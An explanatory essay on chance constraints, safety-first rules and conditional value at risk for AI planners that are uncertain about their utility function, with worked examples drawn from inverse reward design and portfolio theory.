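# Chance constraints and tail-risk limits for AI plans when the utility function is uncertain

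## Planning with several candidate utility functions

A chance constraint requires the probability of an unacceptable result to stay below a stated limit. A tail-risk limit restricts how bad results may be, on average, in the worst few per cent of cases. Engineers and fund managers use these rules when they know what they want but not what will happen, such as how hard the wind will blow or how far a share price will fall. The same rules can govern an AI system that is uncertain about the goal itself. Such a system has several candidate utility functions, each with a probability, and has to act before anyone has settled which one is right.

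Planning with several candidate utility functions comes from the assistance problem, in which an AI assistant should help a person get what that person values but must learn what that is, because only the person knows. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) treat this as a game in which the human sends signals about her preferences and the machine then decides whether to act or to defer to her. If she is perfectly rational, the machine always stays under her supervision, but if she is only boundedly rational, and so sometimes errs, they prove that it stays there only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about her utility function instead of relying on a single best guess.

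### Utility functions and plans

A utility function gives every possible result a number, with higher numbers for better results. The numbers also determine which gambles are worth taking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, if someone's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms, then some utility function's expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as that person does. The function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying it by a positive number and adding any constant leaves the ranking unchanged. This freedom is harmless with one utility function but causes trouble with several, because the agent has to compare numbers from different scales.

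Most of the technical work uses the Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state. A plan, which the technical literature calls a policy, is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Following a plan produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's utility is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. A candidate reward function therefore determines a candidate utility function, and the two terms are interchangeable for most purposes here.

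### Where the probabilities come from

The agent begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate utility function before any evidence. After observing a person's behaviour, it calculates how likely that behaviour would be if each candidate were the right one. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by this likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to one, which gives the posterior. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) describes as the general pattern of Bayesian learning.

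The hard part is the likelihood, which needs a model of how people behave given what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers most of the cases. Treat whatever the person did as a choice c from a set of options, translate each option into robot behaviour, and suppose that

P(c | U) = exp(β·U(c)) / Σ exp(β·U(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose a person compares two routes. Candidate A rates the first route 2 points higher, candidate B rates it 2 points lower, the prior is even and β is 1. If the person picks the first route, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second choice of the same kind takes it to 0.98. Even pressing an off switch fits the formula, since the person could have done nothing. The robot can compare what it was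 about to do with stopping where it stood, and infer that the person preferred the second.

Demonstrations are the most studied evidence about the utility function. Inferring a reward function from them is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Ramachandran and Amir gave it its Bayesian form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their four-state example, the expert keeps taking one action, and at least three quite different reward functions, each rewarding a different state, explain the behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, and that real demonstrations are few. Their method computes an approximate posterior at a scale that earlier Bayesian methods could not reach, including for two Atari games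 learned from raw pixels. On 100 small grid worlds, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in about 90% of states. An earlier scalable method's intervals contained it in only 52%, so an agent relying on that posterior would have been badly overconfident about the true reward.

An agent can also ask people what they want. But Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, stress that people find it very hard to put precise numbers on how much they want things. People also easily confuse a state that is good in itself with one that only leads to something good. Regan and Boutilier instead ask yes-or-no questions about whether a reward exceeds some bound, and each answer narrows the range of possible reward functions. Developers of language models ask a simpler question, which is which of two answers is better. The usual reward model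 trained on those comparisons outputs a single score with no measure of its reliability. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of adding one. A common choice is an ensemble, in which several small scoring networks sit on top of one language model and the spread of their scores is used in place of a posterior. The quality of the result depended most on the size of the underlying model and how it was initialised. This is a little worrying, because the "uncertainty about values" in such a system comes partly from engineering choices unrelated to anyone's values.

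The last and least obvious source of candidate utility functions is a reward function that a designer has already written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the written function as evidence about the goal rather than as its definition. The paper calls the written function a proxy and assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The likelihood of a proxy under a given true reward function therefore depends only on how well a robot following the proxy would do in the training environment, as scored by the true function.

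### Uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about values

An agent with several candidate utility functions is unsure both what its plan will lead to and how good that would be. Dietrich (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, calls the first empirical uncertainty and the second normative uncertainty, and represents a fully resolved situation as a pair of one outcome and one valuation. If the outcome and valuation are independent, the probability of the pair is the product of their probabilities.

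An agent can apply a rule for choosing plans to pairs of outcomes and candidate utility functions in two ways. In pooled application, it applies the rule to the whole distribution over pairs, which treats bad luck and a wrong view of value alike. In nested application, it first averages utility over outcomes for each candidate utility function, then applies the rule to those averages.

For plain expected value the choice makes no difference, provided that each candidate assigns a gamble the average value of its outcomes. Dietrich proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, and gives an example where it fails. One option has a certain outcome worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. A second option is a coin flip between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and one worth 0 on both. If both valuations are risk-averse and assign the coin flip a value of 1 rather than its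 average of 2, averaging across valuations gives the first option 2 and the second 1, although each offers an even chance of 4 or 0. The candidate utility functions below meet the condition.

The choice between nested and pooled application still matters a great deal for cautious rules. Suppose a plan's result is worth 20 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, whichever candidate is right. Nested application averages over outcomes first, giving the plan a score of 8 under every candidate, so no rule applied to those scores can detect the possible loss. Pooled application keeps the one-in-ten chance of −100 in the distribution that the rule evaluates. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) deliberately uses nested application to address epistemic risk, which comes from not knowing the right reward function, separately from aleatoric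 risk, which comes from chance in the world. That is reasonable if the aim is to guard against having the wrong goal, but the resulting plan may still carry a large risk of bad outcomes.

### Expected utility and the mean utility function

Suppose an agent has three candidate utility functions on a common scale, with posterior probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and three plans to choose from. Each score below is a plan's expected utility under one candidate, so any rule applied across a row is nested, with the expectation over outcomes taken first.

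| Plan | U1 (0.90) | U2 (0.07) | U3 (0.03) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 20 | −1000 | 61.4 | −1000 |
| Moderate | 60 | −10 | −20 | 52.7 | −20 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Cautious plan is an example of a fallback plan, a low-impact plan that is acceptable under every candidate utility function. The Bold plan is excellent if the most probable candidate is correct but catastrophic if U3 is correct.

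The textbook advice is to maximise expected utility, averaging over candidates as well as outcomes. Boutilier (2003) calls the quantity "expected expected utility" and warns that the decisions it yields depend on how each utility function happens to be represented. Write pᵢ for the probability of candidate Uᵢ, x for the outcome and π for the plan. Then

Σᵢ pᵢ E[Uᵢ(x) | π] = E[Σᵢ pᵢ Uᵢ(x) | π]

= E[Ū(x) | π], where Ū = Σᵢ pᵢ Uᵢ.

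The first step uses only the fact that a sum of averages is the average of the sum. The second defines the bracketed term as Ū, the mean utility function. An agent that maximises expected utility over its posterior therefore chooses as it would if it were certain that Ū was correct. Ramachandran and Amir prove the same for Markov decision processes. The value of a fixed plan is linear in the rewards, so the best plan under the posterior is the optimal plan for the mean reward function. They see this as an advantage because it replaces a difficult optimisation with a standard one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that planning in expectation discards the uncertainty they had worked hard to compute.

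Averaging ignores only the spread of a plan's scores across the candidates. U3 still counts in the example, since it takes 30 points off Bold's average. But a fourth plan that scored 61.4 under all three candidates would tie with Bold, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the fourth plan. Bajgar and colleagues measured such a spread, scaling returns so that a random plan earns 0 and the best plan for the true reward earns 100. Plans optimised for the mean reward, using the most accurate posterior available, earned 112.1 on average across that posterior but 59.9 in its worst tenth.

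The choice of Bold is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from U1 to U3 lowers Bold's expected utility to 50.4, below Moderate's 51.9, and few methods of estimating a posterior could reliably distinguish 3% from 4%. The algebra also assumes that a plan's outcomes do not depend on which candidate is right. This assumption fails if the agent can ask questions along the way, because the answers will depend on which candidate is right. Decision theorists disagree about whether disregarding the spread is a mistake.

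### The worst-case rule

An alternative is the worst-case rule, or maximin, which selects the plan whose lowest score across the candidate utility functions is highest. In the table, this is Cautious, whose lowest score is 5, compared with −20 for Moderate and −1000 for Bold.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the rule's usefulness with a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where possible and avoiding grass. She writes a reward function that works well on test maps of dirt and grass. When the robot is in use, it encounters lava, which Alice had not considered. Her function does not penalise lava, so a robot that optimises the function as written drives into it.

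Suppose the robot treats Alice's proxy reward function as evidence of what she wants. Her maps contained no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava and one that rewards it would have produced the same behaviour on them, and her proxy is equally likely under both. The robot's beliefs about the reward for lava therefore stay the same as its prior. If that prior is symmetric around zero, the mean reward for lava is zero, and a robot that maximises expected utility crosses it as if it were neutral ground. A robot that follows the worst-case rule instead draws a set of reward functions from the posterior and picks the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them. Some of the sampled functions penalise lava severely, so this robot goes round it.

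In the experiments, the test maps were 5% lava, and robots that planned for the worst case across the sampled utility functions avoided it far more reliably than robots that took the designer's function literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw numbers describing each patch of ground. Results were weaker when the designer's function ran on the output of a terrain classifier, because a classifier that has never seen lava may label it as the target. Taking the minimum separately at each step is more conservative than taking it once for the whole trajectory, but it worked better because each sampled function then needs to capture the danger of only one type of terrain. The method also needs a reference point, because shifting the zero of a candidate function can change the worst-case choice, though it would never change an expected-utility choice.

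Sampling also makes the worst-case rule depend on probabilities. Applied to all the candidates, the rule ignores probabilities and would choose Cautious in the table even if U3 had a probability of one in a million. But an agent working from samples considers only the candidates it draws. With 50 independent draws, it has a 22% chance of missing U3, in which case the rule chooses Bold, whose lowest score is then 20.

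The worst-case rule's greater weakness is overcaution. It keeps the robot off lava, but also off anything else its designer failed to mention, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, "a giant pot of gold". Brown and colleagues give the example of a vacuum cleaner that refuses to cross a patch of red flooring because it might be lava. A car that meets an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the carpet should mostly carry on, because a mistake would do little harm. The worst-case rule has no setting that an engineer could adjust to suit the two cases.

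Regan and Boutilier also find maximin too conservative, and propose minimising the largest regret instead. The regret of a plan under a candidate is the gap between its score and the best score any plan could get under that candidate. In the table, the largest regret is 1005 for Bold, 95 for Cautious (how much less it scores than Bold if U1 is right) and 40 for Moderate, so the agent picks Moderate. This is more sensible than either extreme, but the rule ignores the probabilities. Chance constraints and tail-risk limits use them, and give the designer a number to set.

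## Chance constraints and safety-first rules

Chance constraints began as a reaction against the worst-case rule. In the 1950s Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were scheduling heating-oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey (*Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, 1958). Demand depended on the weather, and they first modelled the problem as a game against nature, which led to a worst-case solution. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues later recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972) that it seemed wrong to attribute such "clairvoyant malevolence" to the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would create more demand than it could supply, as had already happened several times. The modellers therefore wanted a way to express a policy that holds almost always. Charnes and Cooper generalized the idea in *Chance-Constrained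 Programming* (1959).

### The constraint over candidate utility functions

In the original form, the planner picks the plan with the best average result among those that satisfy some condition with at least a stated probability. For an agent that is uncertain about values, the natural condition is that utility should not fall below a threshold t. In the same notation as before, with ε for the permitted probability, the pooled version is

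Σᵢ pᵢ P(Uᵢ(x) < t | π) ≤ ε.

The nested version takes each plan's expected score under each candidate, Vᵢ(π) = E[Uᵢ(x) | π], and adds up the probabilities of the candidates whose scores are too low:

Σᵢ pᵢ · 1[Vᵢ(π) < t] ≤ ε,

where the bracket equals 1 if the score is below t and 0 otherwise. The two can disagree completely. For the earlier gamble between 20 and −100, the failure probability at t = 0 is zero in the nested version and 0.10 in the pooled one.

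Suppose the threshold is 0 and ε = 0.05 for the three plans in the earlier table. Cautious never falls below zero, so it satisfies the constraint. Bold also satisfies it, because it falls below zero only under U3, which has probability 0.03. Moderate falls below zero under U2 and U3, which have a combined probability of 0.10, so the agent must reject it. Of the two remaining plans, Bold has the higher expected utility. The constraint therefore allows Bold, whose worst score is −1000, even though it rules out Moderate, whose worst score is −20.

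The nested version rejects any plan that fails under a candidate utility function whose probability is above ε. If a plan fails under only one candidate, and that candidate's probability is below ε, the plan is still allowed, however bad it is under that candidate. Here, failing under either U1 or U2 is enough to rule out a plan, but failing under U3 rules it out only if the plan also fails under another candidate.

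Charnes and colleagues consider it a strength of the method that the planner does not have to specify in advance which situations will be the exceptions, because the optimisation determines them. This is convenient when the uncertainty is about weather, but when it is about values, the optimiser decides which candidate utility functions to disregard, and it will tend to disregard those that would require the largest sacrifice in the plan's objective.

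They also distinguish a constraint on the total probability of failure from one on the conditional probability, which the agent must meet again each time it learns something. The difference matters if the agent will learn something before it acts. Suppose it is about to ask a question, and the answer has a 0.1 probability of raising the probability of U3 to 0.30 and will otherwise lower it to zero. An agent that follows Bold whatever the answer has a total failure probability of 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, and so meets the constraint on the total probability. The constraint on the conditional probability would forbid Bold if the answer raised the probability of U3 to 0.30.

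### Individual and joint constraints

An agent often has several requirements to meet, such as one per task. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of failing one requirement, and each requirement can have its own ε. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of failing at least one of them. Miller and Wagner first analysed the joint kind in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

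The difference between individual and joint limits is large when there are many requirements. Ten individual constraints at 5% each allow about a 40% chance of at least one failure if the failures are independent, and up to 50% if no two failures happen together. A planner can guarantee a joint limit of 5% by setting each of the ten limits to 0.5%, since the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities.

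That division can make the individual limits much stricter than necessary when the uncertainty is about values, because the same mistaken belief about the goal may make every task fail at once. If all ten tasks fail under U3 and under nothing else, the probability of at least one failure is only 3%, which satisfies a joint constraint at 5%, but individual limits of 0.5% would forbid all ten tasks. If instead each task fails under a different candidate, each with a probability of 3%, every task meets an individual limit of 5%, but the probability of at least one failure is 30%. So the designer has to decide what counts as one failure before choosing ε.

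### Roy, Telser and Kataoka

Investment theorists developed closely related rules at about the same time. Ding and Lu define the three best known in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*. Each rule uses a floor (the threshold), a permitted probability, or both.

Roy's rule, from 1952, fixes the floor and minimises the probability of falling below it. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, fixed both the floor and the permitted probability, and maximised expected return among the portfolios that qualify. Kataoka (1963), in *A stochastic programming model*, fixed only the permitted probability and maximised the floor subject to that limit. Telser's rule is the chance-constrained problem just worked through, with expected return in place of expected utility. Insurers traditionally reasoned the same way. In the classical theory, as *The Utility Concept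 Applied to the Theory of Insurance* reconstructs it, a company picks the reinsurance contract with the highest expected profit, subject to a condition on the probability of ruin.

Kataoka's secured floor is the plan's value at risk, the highest utility level that the plan falls below with probability at most ε. The figures for the three plans are as follows.

| Plan | Expected utility | Probability of scoring below 0 | Probability of scoring below 10 | Value at risk (ε = 0.05) |
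|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 61.4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 20 |
| Moderate | 52.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −10 |
| Cautious | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Roy's rule selects Cautious when the floor is 0, because Cautious never fails, but selects Bold when the floor is 10, because Cautious then always fails. A designer who raised the floor to be more demanding would make the agent more reckless. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, describes the same effect in investors who care about a survival level of wealth and are already below it. They seek risk because a gamble may be their only way to reach that level. He considers this behavior realistic and cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. It is much less desirable in an AI system that has a safe fallback plan.

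Kataoka's rule doesn't require the designer to set a floor, so it avoids this problem. At ε = 0.05 it still selects Bold, which has a secured floor of 20, compared with 5 for Cautious. At ε = 0.02 the agent can no longer disregard U3, so the secured floors become −1000, −20 and 5, and the rule selects Cautious.

Kataoka's rule is connected to the worst-case rule. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) considers an agent that is unsure of the state of the world and proves that a plan's value at risk equals the highest worst-case score it can have over a set of states with probability at least 1 − ε. The plan reaches its minimum score over any such set with probability at least 1 − ε, so that minimum cannot exceed the value at risk. The states in which the plan scores at least its value at risk also form such a set, so the minimum over that set equals the value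 at risk.

If candidate utility functions take the place of states, Kataoka's rule becomes the worst-case rule, except that the agent may leave out candidates with a total probability of up to ε. In the example, the agent can leave out U3 but not U2. This removes much of the overcaution, since a candidate with a probability of one in a million can no longer determine the choice, but it also removes the worst-case rule's protection if such a candidate is correct.

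### Roy's ratio

Calculating these probabilities exactly is often hard, and the early literature relied heavily on a shortcut. Suppose that a plan's utility is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

P(U < t) = Φ((t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Since Φ always increases, the failure probability is lowest when (μ − t)/σ is highest. This is Roy's ratio, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the floor. If the floor is the riskless rate of return, it is the same as the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of a fund's performance.

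The other two rules simplify in the same way. A chance constraint at ε = 0.05 becomes μ − 1.645σ ≥ t, because a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. Telser's rule then maximises μ subject to that inequality, and Kataoka's rule maximises μ − 1.645σ. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, call a problem like this, with all the random elements removed, a "deterministic equivalent".

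Roy's ratio has some justification even without normality. Chebyshev's inequality states that, for any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of landing k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². With the floor below the mean, setting k = (μ − t)/σ gives

P(U ≤ t) ≤ σ²/(μ − t)².

Maximising the ratio therefore minimises an upper bound on the failure probability, whatever the shape of the distribution. *A Comment on "Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion"* credits Roy with this point in reply to a later author who had assumed normality to reach the same result.

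Chebyshev's inequality is general, so its bound is loose. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Risk Modeling*, calculate that meeting a constraint with probability 87.5% requires a margin of 1.14 standard deviations if the distribution is normal and 2.83 under Chebyshev's inequality. At 95%, the margins are 1.645 and 4.47.

These are not small differences, as the running example shows. Across the three candidates, Bold has a standard deviation of about 188 and Moderate one of about 22. Apply the same constraint, with t = 0 and ε = 0.05, in three ways:

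- With the exact probabilities, Bold and Cautious pass, and the agent chooses Bold.
- With the normal formula, Moderate passes (52.7 − 1.645 × 21.9 is about 17) and Bold fails badly, so the agent chooses Moderate.
- With Chebyshev's inequality, Moderate needs a margin of 98 and has only 52.7, so only Cautious passes.

The normal formula arguably gives the most sensible answer here, but by luck. It puts Moderate's failure probability at 0.8% when the true figure is 10%, and Bold's at 37% when it is really 3%. It penalises Bold because a score of −1000 inflates the standard deviation, which therefore reflects some of the severity that the exact constraint leaves out. Normality is a fair assumption if the posterior over reward weights is roughly bell-shaped and a plan's score is a weighted sum of them, but a poor one if the posterior consists of a few sharply different hypotheses about what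 people want.

Ding and Lu compare the three rules for portfolios when investors can hold negative amounts of an asset. All three select the same portfolio only if the permitted probability equals the lowest failure probability that any portfolio can achieve for the given floor. If the investor permits a higher probability, Telser's rule selects a portfolio that fails with exactly that probability, because taking more risk raises the expected return. If the floor is at or above the mean return of the least risky portfolio, the rules of Roy and Telser have no finite solution. With Roy's rule, the investor can always improve the ratio a little by taking larger positive and negative positions. Kataoka's rule still gives an answer, provided ε is small enough.

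### Counting failures and ignoring their size

The problem with Bold comes from the form of the constraint and would remain even if we knew the probabilities exactly. A chance constraint limits only the probability of failure, so a score of −1 counts the same as a score of −1000.

Roy's and Kataoka's rules do not depend on the size of the failure. Changing Bold's score under U3 from −1,000 to −1,000,000 leaves every probability and secured floor in the table the same. Samuelson remarks in *Risk and Uncertainty* that someone who maximises expected utility cannot in general also maximise the probability of some gain, and the two aims clearly conflict here.

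Telser's rule does a little better, since the loss still lowers the mean that the agent is maximising. But the constraint can be worse than no constraint. Suppose Bold scores −1500 under U3. Its expected utility is then 46.4, below Moderate's 52.7, so an agent that simply maximised expected utility would choose Moderate. The constraint rules out Moderate because it fails too often, so the constrained agent must choose between Bold and Cautious, and it chooses Bold. For any loss between 1290 and 2880, a constraint meant for safety moves the agent in this way from a plan with small possible losses to one with a catastrophic possible loss.

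Arzac reaches a related conclusion from utility theory. With a fixed ε, no gain in expected wealth can compensate for any rise in the failure probability above the limit. This conflicts with the continuity and independence axioms behind expected utility, so no utility function can reproduce the choices. The nearest consistent alternative subtracts a fixed penalty k for each failure, so the agent maximises E[U] − k·P(U < t). The penalty is the same however far the plan falls below the threshold. In the running example, the agent never chooses Moderate, which has a lower mean and a higher failure probability than Bold, and it chooses Cautious over Bold only when k exceeds 1880.

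Arzac also shows that fixing ε can select a plan that is not optimal under any such penalty. In his example with two risky assets, the best portfolio for a permitted failure probability of 0.55 has a mean of 0.97. A more cautious portfolio fails with probability 0.35 and has a mean of 0.89, and a bolder one fails with probability 0.75 and has a mean of 1.12. Tossing a coin to choose between these two gives the same failure probability of 0.55 with a higher mean, 1.005. He advises calculating the best plan for every value of ε and comparing the trade-offs before choosing.

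McCarl and Spreen criticize the method for ignoring what happens once the constraint is broken. The only basis they find for it in decision theory is Herbert Simon's principle of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough result.

Counting failures without measuring their severity loses little when something limits the damage or someone else deals with it. To its owners, a firm's bankruptcy is much the same whether the firm owes a little too much or a great deal too much. When Standard Oil could not meet demand, people outside the company took extraordinary measures to deal with the crisis. An agent with several candidate utility functions has no such assurance. A plan may be a minor nuisance under one candidate and an irreversible disaster under another, and the constraint treats the two alike once both count as failures.

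### Several thresholds

The obvious reply is that one threshold is too few. A designer can set a series of them, and allow mild failures fairly often and severe ones almost never:

P(U < t₁) ≤ ε₁, P(U < t₂) ≤ ε₂, and so on, with t₁ > t₂ > … and ε₁ > ε₂ > …

The formalism already allows this, since Charnes and colleagues let each constraint have its own probability level. A joint constraint would not work, because any plan that stays above 0 also stays above −100. The probability of meeting both requirements is therefore the probability of meeting the stricter one, and the lower threshold would have no effect. For the same reason, the permitted probability of falling below a threshold must be smaller for lower thresholds.

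The designer could keep the first constraint, a 5% limit on scores below 0, and add a 1% limit on scores below −100. Bold now fails the second constraint, since it scores −1000 with probability 0.03, and Moderate still fails the first. Only Cautious is left, so the agent avoids the catastrophe but gives up nearly all the potential gain. Adding a limit on severe losses without loosening the limit on mild ones can easily make an agent useless in this way. To get Moderate, the designer must also loosen the first limit, say to 15%. Moderate then meets both constraints, Bold still fails the second, and the agent chooses Moderate, with an expected utility of 52.7.

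Tiers also change which candidates can block a plan. With a 1% limit at −100, U3 can block any plan it scores as catastrophic, but not one it scores as merely bad. This seems the right way to treat an improbable candidate under which a great deal is at stake. A candidate with a probability of 0.5% cannot block a plan by itself under either tier, so the designer would need a third tier with a lower probability limit for such a candidate to block one.

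One measure of the tiers' protection is the limit they place on a plan's average shortfall below 0, where scores above 0 count as no shortfall. This average equals the area under the plan's failure-probability curve to the left of 0. If no score can be lower than −1000, the two tiers limit that area to 0.15 × 100 + 0.01 × 900 = 24, while the single constraint at 5% limits it only to 0.05 × 1000 = 50. Both figures depend on the assumed lowest score. Without one, the severe tier allows a 1% chance of a loss of any size, because the tiers ignore how far scores fall below the last threshold. A designer can fix this by forbidding scores below some level outright, but that brings back the worst-case rule for the most extreme outcomes.

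More tiers give finer control. In the limit, the designer sets a maximum probability of falling below each possible threshold. These limits define a reference gamble, and the plan must be at least as good as that gamble by first-degree stochastic dominance, a condition Arzac traces to Massé and Morlat. Under this condition, one distribution is at least as good as another for everyone who prefers more to less, whatever their attitude to risk, exactly when its probability of falling below each level is no higher. The standard is principled, but few designers could say with confidence which reference gamble they want.

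The severe tiers also need good estimates of small probabilities. An agent that checks a 1% limit by drawing candidates from its posterior needs about 300 draws without a failure to be 95% confident that the limit holds. A 0.1% limit needs about 3000. Even then, the agent has checked only its own posterior, which may give improbable candidates probabilities that are wrong by a factor of ten. A threshold such as −100 must also mean the same thing under every candidate, which requires putting the utility functions on a common scale.

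Some planners limit the average shortfall directly instead of using tiers. McCarl and Spreen describe Target MOTAD, a method developed for farm planning that maximises expected income while capping the average amount by which income falls short of a target. In the running example, with a target of 0, Bold's average shortfall is 30 (a 3% chance of missing by 1000) and Moderate's is 1.3. Any cap between 1.3 and 30 rules out Bold and allows Moderate, with one constraint instead of two. McCarl and Spreen add that there is no theory of how to choose the target or the cap. Conditional value at risk, which averages utility over the worst ε share of the probability, also accounts for severity and needs no target.

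## Conditional value at risk across utility functions

To calculate a plan's conditional value at risk (CVaR) in nested application, the agent ranks the candidate utility functions by the plan's expected score under each. It then takes candidates, starting with the lowest score, until their probabilities add up to ε, and averages their scores. Usually only part of the last candidate's probability fits within ε, so only that part counts toward the average.

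Take Bold at ε = 0.05. U3 fills 0.03 of the worst 0.05, and part of U2's probability fills the other 0.02, so the two scores get weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

0.6 × (−1000) + 0.4 × 20 = −592.

With the same weights, Moderate has a CVaR of 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−10) = −16, and Cautious has a CVaR of 5. Suppose the designer sets a floor of −20 on CVaR, and the agent maximises expected utility among the plans that meet it. Bold falls below the floor, so the agent chooses Moderate. Chance constraints required two thresholds and some tuning to produce the same choice. CVaR also depends on the size of a loss. If Bold scored −1,000,000 under U3, its CVaR would fall to −599,992, while its value at risk (VaR) would still be 20.

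| Plan | Worst case | CVaR, ε = 0.05 | CVaR, ε = 0.10 | CVaR, ε = 0.50 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | −1000 | −592 | −286 | 22.8 | 61.4 |
| Moderate | −20 | −16 | −13 | 45.4 | 52.7 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Raising ε moves the rule from the worst case towards expected utility. In this example, CVaR is the worst score when ε is 0.03 or below, and the mean when ε is 1. An agent that maximised only CVaR would choose Cautious for ε below about 0.13, Moderate up to about 0.78, and Bold above that. So a designer could give a vacuum cleaner a larger ε than a car, which the worst-case rule does not allow.

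### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

A common definition of CVaR is the average of all scores at or below the VaR. Brown and colleagues point out that this works only for continuous distributions, whereas a posterior over reward functions is usually a finite set of samples. For Bold, the scores at or below the VaR of 20 belong to U2 and U3, which together have a probability of 0.10, so this definition would give −286 instead of −592. Brown and colleagues instead use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which holds for any distribution:

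CVaR_ε[X] = max over c of { c − E[(c − X)₊] / ε }.

Here X is the plan's score, c is a cutoff, and (c − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls below c, or zero if it doesn't. The expectation is the average shortfall that Target MOTAD caps, except that here the formula determines the target. For Bold, a cutoff of 20 gives an average shortfall of 0.03 × 1020 = 30.6, so the formula gives 20 − 30.6/0.05 = −592. Cutoffs of 0 and 100 give lower values, −600 and −672.

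The best cutoff is the VaR. Raising c by one point adds one to the first term, but it also raises the average shortfall by the probability of scoring below c, which the formula divides by ε and subtracts. The increase raises the total as long as that probability is less than ε. An optimiser can therefore search for the plan and the cutoff at the same time, without first working out which candidates make up the tail. CVaR is never higher than VaR, so a plan whose CVaR is at least t also satisfies the chance constraint at t, and planners often use CVaR as a convex substitute for that constraint.

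### Coherence

Brown and colleagues also prefer CVaR to VaR because CVaR is coherent, meaning that it satisfies four conditions that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 for measures of financial risk. When the scenarios are candidate utility functions rather than the market states they considered, each condition becomes a claim about how an agent should treat disagreement among those functions.

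Monotonicity means that if one plan scores at least as high as another under every candidate utility function, the measure does not rate it lower. The normal formula μ − 1.645σ violates this. A plan that scores 5 under U1 and U2 and 1000 under U3 is never worse than Cautious, but its large standard deviation gives it a value of about −244, compared with 5 for Cautious. An agent using the formula would therefore turn down a chance of a large gain with no added risk.

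Translation invariance means that adding a constant to a plan's score under every candidate utility function raises the plan's CVaR by the same constant. Positive homogeneity means that multiplying all the scores by a positive number multiplies the CVaR by that number. CVaR is therefore in units of utility, and changing the unit for all candidates does not change the ranking of plans. Neither condition covers a change to only one candidate, which can change the ranking, so CVaR depends on how the designer puts the candidates on a common scale.

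The fourth condition is superadditivity. When the utilities of two tasks add, the value of doing both must be at least the sum of their separate values. In finance this is called subadditivity, because risk is measured in losses. VaR violates this condition. Suppose each of two tasks scores 10, except that the first scores −100 under one candidate and the second scores −100 under another, each with probability 0.04. At ε = 0.05, each task has a VaR of 10, so an agent that checked them separately would find nothing wrong. Doing both has a VaR of −90, because the probability that one of them scores −100 is 0.08.

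Each task has a CVaR of −78, and the pair has a CVaR of −90, well above the sum of −156. If the same candidate made both tasks fail, the pair's CVaR would equal that sum. A designer can therefore divide a CVaR floor among several tasks and be sure that the overall floor holds if each task meets its share, however the failures overlap.

The last two conditions also imply that, in nested application, the CVaR of a coin toss between two plans is at least the average of their separate CVaRs, and it can be much higher. Suppose two candidate utility functions are equally probable, and one plan scores 10 under the first and −10 under the second, while another plan does the reverse. Each plan has a CVaR of −10 at ε = 0.05. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected score of 0 under both candidates, and so a CVaR of 0, even though the agent will carry out one plan or the other and the result will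 be worth 10 or −10. Pooled application treats the coin as another source of randomness and leaves the CVaR at −10.

An awkward result of this hedging is that, in the running example, an agent allowed to randomise could choose Bold instead of Moderate about 0.7% of the time and still meet the floor of −20.

### CVaR as distrust of the posterior

CVaR has an equivalent form in which the agent keeps the ordinary expectation but doubts its own probabilities. Write qᵢ for a revised probability of candidate i. Then

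CVaR_ε(π) = min over q of Σᵢ qᵢ Vᵢ(π), where Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/ε.

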